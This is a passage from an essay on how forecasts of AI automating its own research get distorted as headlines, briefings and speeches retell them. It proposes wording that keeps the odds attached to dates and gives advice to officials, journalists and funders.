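| 2031 to 2040 | 26% | 78% |
| After 2040, or never | 22% | |

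The group's summary reads: "Our most likely year for automated AI research is 2028, although our uncertainty is wide. Governments should act now." The summary is accurate, but other people will shorten it.

| Retelling | Wording | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "AI will automate its own research by 2028, experts warn" | the 68% chance that it will not have happened by the end of 2028 |
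| Briefing note | "Forecasters expect automated AI research in 2028 and advise immediate action" | the 80% chance that it will not happen in 2028; what "automated" means; which actions depend on the date |
| Speech | "We expect machines to outthink us within two years" | the forecasters, the odds and the event itself |

The headline writer and the official who wrote the note made ordinary cuts. The summary invited them, because it put a year in one half of a sentence and a vague warning in the other. The speechwriter did something worse by changing the subject from research to intelligence in general, much as von der Leyen's "we expect" replaced "some expect". A better original could begin like this:

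> **A one-in-three chance that AI will run its own research before 2029**
>
> We think there is about a one-in-three chance that AI systems will run an AI company's research before 2029, and about a one-in-five chance that they still won't by the end of 2040. We will count AI systems as running the research if an outside auditor finds that they chose and carried out at least 95% of the company's experiments for three months in a row, without a person approving them. We think governments should make companies report serious incidents regardless of when this happens. Our case for limiting the computing power spent on AI research would be much weaker if we expected AI systems to start running it only after 2040. An AI company pays for a quarter of our work. We wrote this in December 2026 and will revise it in June 2027.

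The title is now the shortest quotation, and it is accurate. Someone can also quote either half of the first sentence alone. "Before 2029" is safer than "by the end of 2028", which a headline writer might shorten to "by 2028". Readers could take that to mean before 2028 begins, which has only a 12% chance.

A speechwriter can still leave out the odds, but only by deleting them from the sentence that contains the date. The median, 2030, belongs in the table below because people would probably turn it into a deadline too if it appeared in the first line.

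### What careful writing cannot do

A careful forecast will probably reach fewer people. A scenario with a range of dates in its title, such as 2033 to after 2050, would have had trouble getting a vice president's attention. The experiments on trust do not show how much smaller the audience would be, since the BBC participants had already opened the article. Keeping a vivid story and putting the odds above it seems a reasonable compromise. But a group that wants attention will be tempted to leave the odds out, and a rival that does so may get the interview instead.

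Officials also want a single number, often for good reasons, because a law needs a starting date and a budget needs a total. Forecasters can give them one that answers the question they face. If a licensing law could take effect in January 2029, the invented forecast's 32% chance that the law would come too late is much more useful than the median year.

Forecasters cannot control how others use their work, but they can check their own summaries before publishing for phrases that would mislead anyone who saw nothing else. Riahi and colleagues could have noticed that "business as usual" was such a phrase, though it would be unfair to blame them for every bank that misused RCP8.5.

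### Officials, journalists and funders

Before officials use a claim about future AI, they should ask for its source, original wording and date. They should also ask which informed person disagrees and what odds that person would give. If a minister hears only that "some experts are sceptical", they can't tell whether the dispute is between 5% and 10% or between 5% and 80%. Staff should keep the answers on file so that they don't have to assemble the evidence after a complaint, as the Commission apparently did.

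*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests three questions for claims about existing systems: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that it can reason like a scientist in general. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so for a forecast the second question becomes what evidence and assumptions support the claim. The third question still applies, and asking it would have revealed the change from "research" to "outthink us".

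Journalists should put the odds in the same sentence as the date. When a forecast changes, they should compare the same measure, such as the old median with the new median. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles says that "estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes". Her BBC experiment suggests that editors can print a range in the opening paragraph without losing readers' trust, at least for official statistics. Most headlines have room for "one-in-three chance".

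Funders should pay for the dull work that follows publication, such as updates, corrections and scoring old predictions. Schmidt thinks scientists could revise climate scenarios every year, instead of about every ten years, if funders made it a priority. Funders should also commission forecasts from people who disagree with the group they already support. They should not judge a project by how many politicians mention it, because that rewards the most quotable date.

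Funders could pay for an experiment that has not yet been done. Researchers would give legislative staff the same AI forecast in different versions, such as a single year, a range or a one-in-three chance, and ask them a week later to write a short note about it for their boss. Comparing the notes with the original would show which wording staff repeat most accurately.
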